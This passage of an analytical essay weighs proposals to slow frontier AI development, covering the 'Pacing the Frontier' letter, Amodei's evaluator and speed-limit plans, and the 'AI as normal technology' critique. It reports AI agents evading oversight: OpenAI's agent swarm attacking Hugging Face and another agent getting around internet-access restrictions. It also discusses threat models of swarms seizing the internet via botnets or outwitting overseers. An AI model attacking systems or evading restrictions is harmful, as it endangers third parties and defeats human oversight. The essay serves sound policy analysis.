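This view has a lot of support inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter.

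The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They want the ability to slow down, and leave open whether to use it. This is a modest request but a sensible place to start, because a company that agreed to slow down today couldn't check what its competitors were training and would have to trust them to slow down too.

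In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

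- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
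- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic of the company's recent discussions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this is not an endorsement of Amodei's whole plan.

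The Future of Life Institute had criticised earlier calls for a pause from Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind as "heavily conditioned". A pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or their other main terms.

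The later proposals answer only part of this criticism. Anthropic did go first on evaluators, and evaluators could make other promises verifiable. But Amodei's September essay describes pacing as giving companies "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models. Two companies could both claim to be taking adequate time while one trained its models twice as fast as the other. A usable agreement might bar a company from starting a training run above a certain size until evaluators have approved its previous model, and name the panel that settles disputes.

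Amodei (2026) moved closer to this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but says that companies are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators need to see a training run to confirm that it has slowed down.

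Governments may be a bigger obstacle than companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper has a point, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which makes it hard to persuade China to slow down. Supporters can reply that the United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and that American companies could start without China because they are ahead.

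Slowing down helps only if companies use the time well. Suppose they are two years away from systems that can outwit their overseers, and alignment research needs three. Halving the pace of progress gives researchers four years, one more than they need. But if half of their work depends on studying new models, which now arrive half as often, the research runs at three-quarters of its former speed and takes all four years. The "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for might therefore allow less research than it seems to.

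If competition keeps the grades low, the leaders' grades should rise together after an agreement and hardly at all before one. If one company held back for a year by itself and stayed at the frontier, that would be strong evidence that it never needed an agreement. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to settle this. If companies slowed down together but still had no plan two years later, competition couldn't have been the main reason they lacked one.

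### Learning as the systems arrive

Companies can also argue that the index's reviewers expect too much too soon, because nobody can write a complete plan for a system nobody has seen. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve alignment with those models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

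Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young". OpenAI built its whole approach on learning from each system how to make the next one safe. A detailed plan from 2023 would probably have covered chatbots that give dangerous answers and included little about hundreds of agents organising a cyberattack on a message board. The company might then have spent years preparing for the wrong problem.

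On this view, the fair test of a company is how well it learns from its failures. A reviewer could check whether the company published what went wrong, whether it changed its tests and safeguards, and whether the same kind of failure happened again. OpenAI would do fairly well on the first two in 2026, because it published a report on the Hugging Face attack and introduced safety cases for training. It would do worse on the third, because another of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access in September, two months after the attack.

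However, a company can learn from a mistake only if it is still in control afterwards and has enough time before the next one. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Governments learn even more slowly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

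A plan can also be useful without being complete. A hospital facing an unknown disease can decide in advance when to isolate a patient without knowing the cure. Similarly, an AI company can decide which warning signs would make it stop, even if it doesn't yet know how to fix the problem.

When Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, it mainly cited what its competitors might do. It hadn't discovered that its models were safer than it expected. Defenders of the companies might point to weakened promises like this one as evidence that rules written in ignorance don't last, but that would be a good answer only if the companies had weakened them because of what they learned about AI.

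If learning gradually produces a plan, grades should rise as the systems get closer, and rise fastest at the companies that study their models most. Anthropic's grade was a D+ in both 2024 and 2026, which is moderate evidence against the view. A D+ when AI does most of Anthropic's research would be much stronger evidence.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the assumption in all of these arguments that companies might soon build superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because after a method is invented, people still have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before they can use those products. These later steps are slow, especially where mistakes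 are dangerous, so society has time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers can't make a model safe by training alone, because safety depends on how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. The better defences are outside the model, such as email filters, limits on what a system can access, and people who can shut it down. One of the index's reviewers made the related complaint that work on a model's internals ignores the circumstances of its use.

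They also argue that fear of superintelligence can lead to harmful policies. If governments restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, those companies gain power and everyone depends on their safeguards. Mistral made a similar argument in its reply to the index, telling Axios that open models outsiders can examine "are the check on that concentration of power". Mistral sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Its statement doesn't address whether superintelligence is likely.

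On this view, a low existential safety grade means little, and raters should put more weight on how companies handle fraud, security flaws and harm to users. One objection is that the companies themselves say they are trying to build superintelligence. Someone who doubts that a company can build a working nuclear reactor should still want it to have a safety plan before it buys uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that planning uses up limited attention and political effort, and that measures against an imagined system may weaken defences against real ones.

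That reply is convincing against a prohibition or a rule that only a few companies can afford to follow, but much weaker against a request for a few published pages on who can stop a training run. Those pages would cost the company almost nothing and would also be useful in an ordinary accident.

The two sides also agree on some important points. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Kapoor also helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists both Narayanan and Russell as senior advisers. The two sides disagree most about how soon such systems could arrive and whether control has to come from the model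 itself.

The attack on Hugging Face fits either view. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can call it a failure of ordinary security that better isolation would have prevented. Amodei sees it as a warning about what a more capable swarm would do.

If AI is a normal technology, companies could keep getting Ds and Fs in existential safety for decades without a catastrophe, and readers would learn little from the grade about which companies cause harm. Better scores on AI tests wouldn't refute this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become more capable long before society changes. Stronger evidence against it would be AI research that speeds itself up and transforms ordinary industries within a few years, or a model that defeats well-designed external safeguards while people are trying to stop it. Evidence of a model defeating safeguards could come too late to be useful,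 which is a good reason to ask companies for a plan even if Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right.
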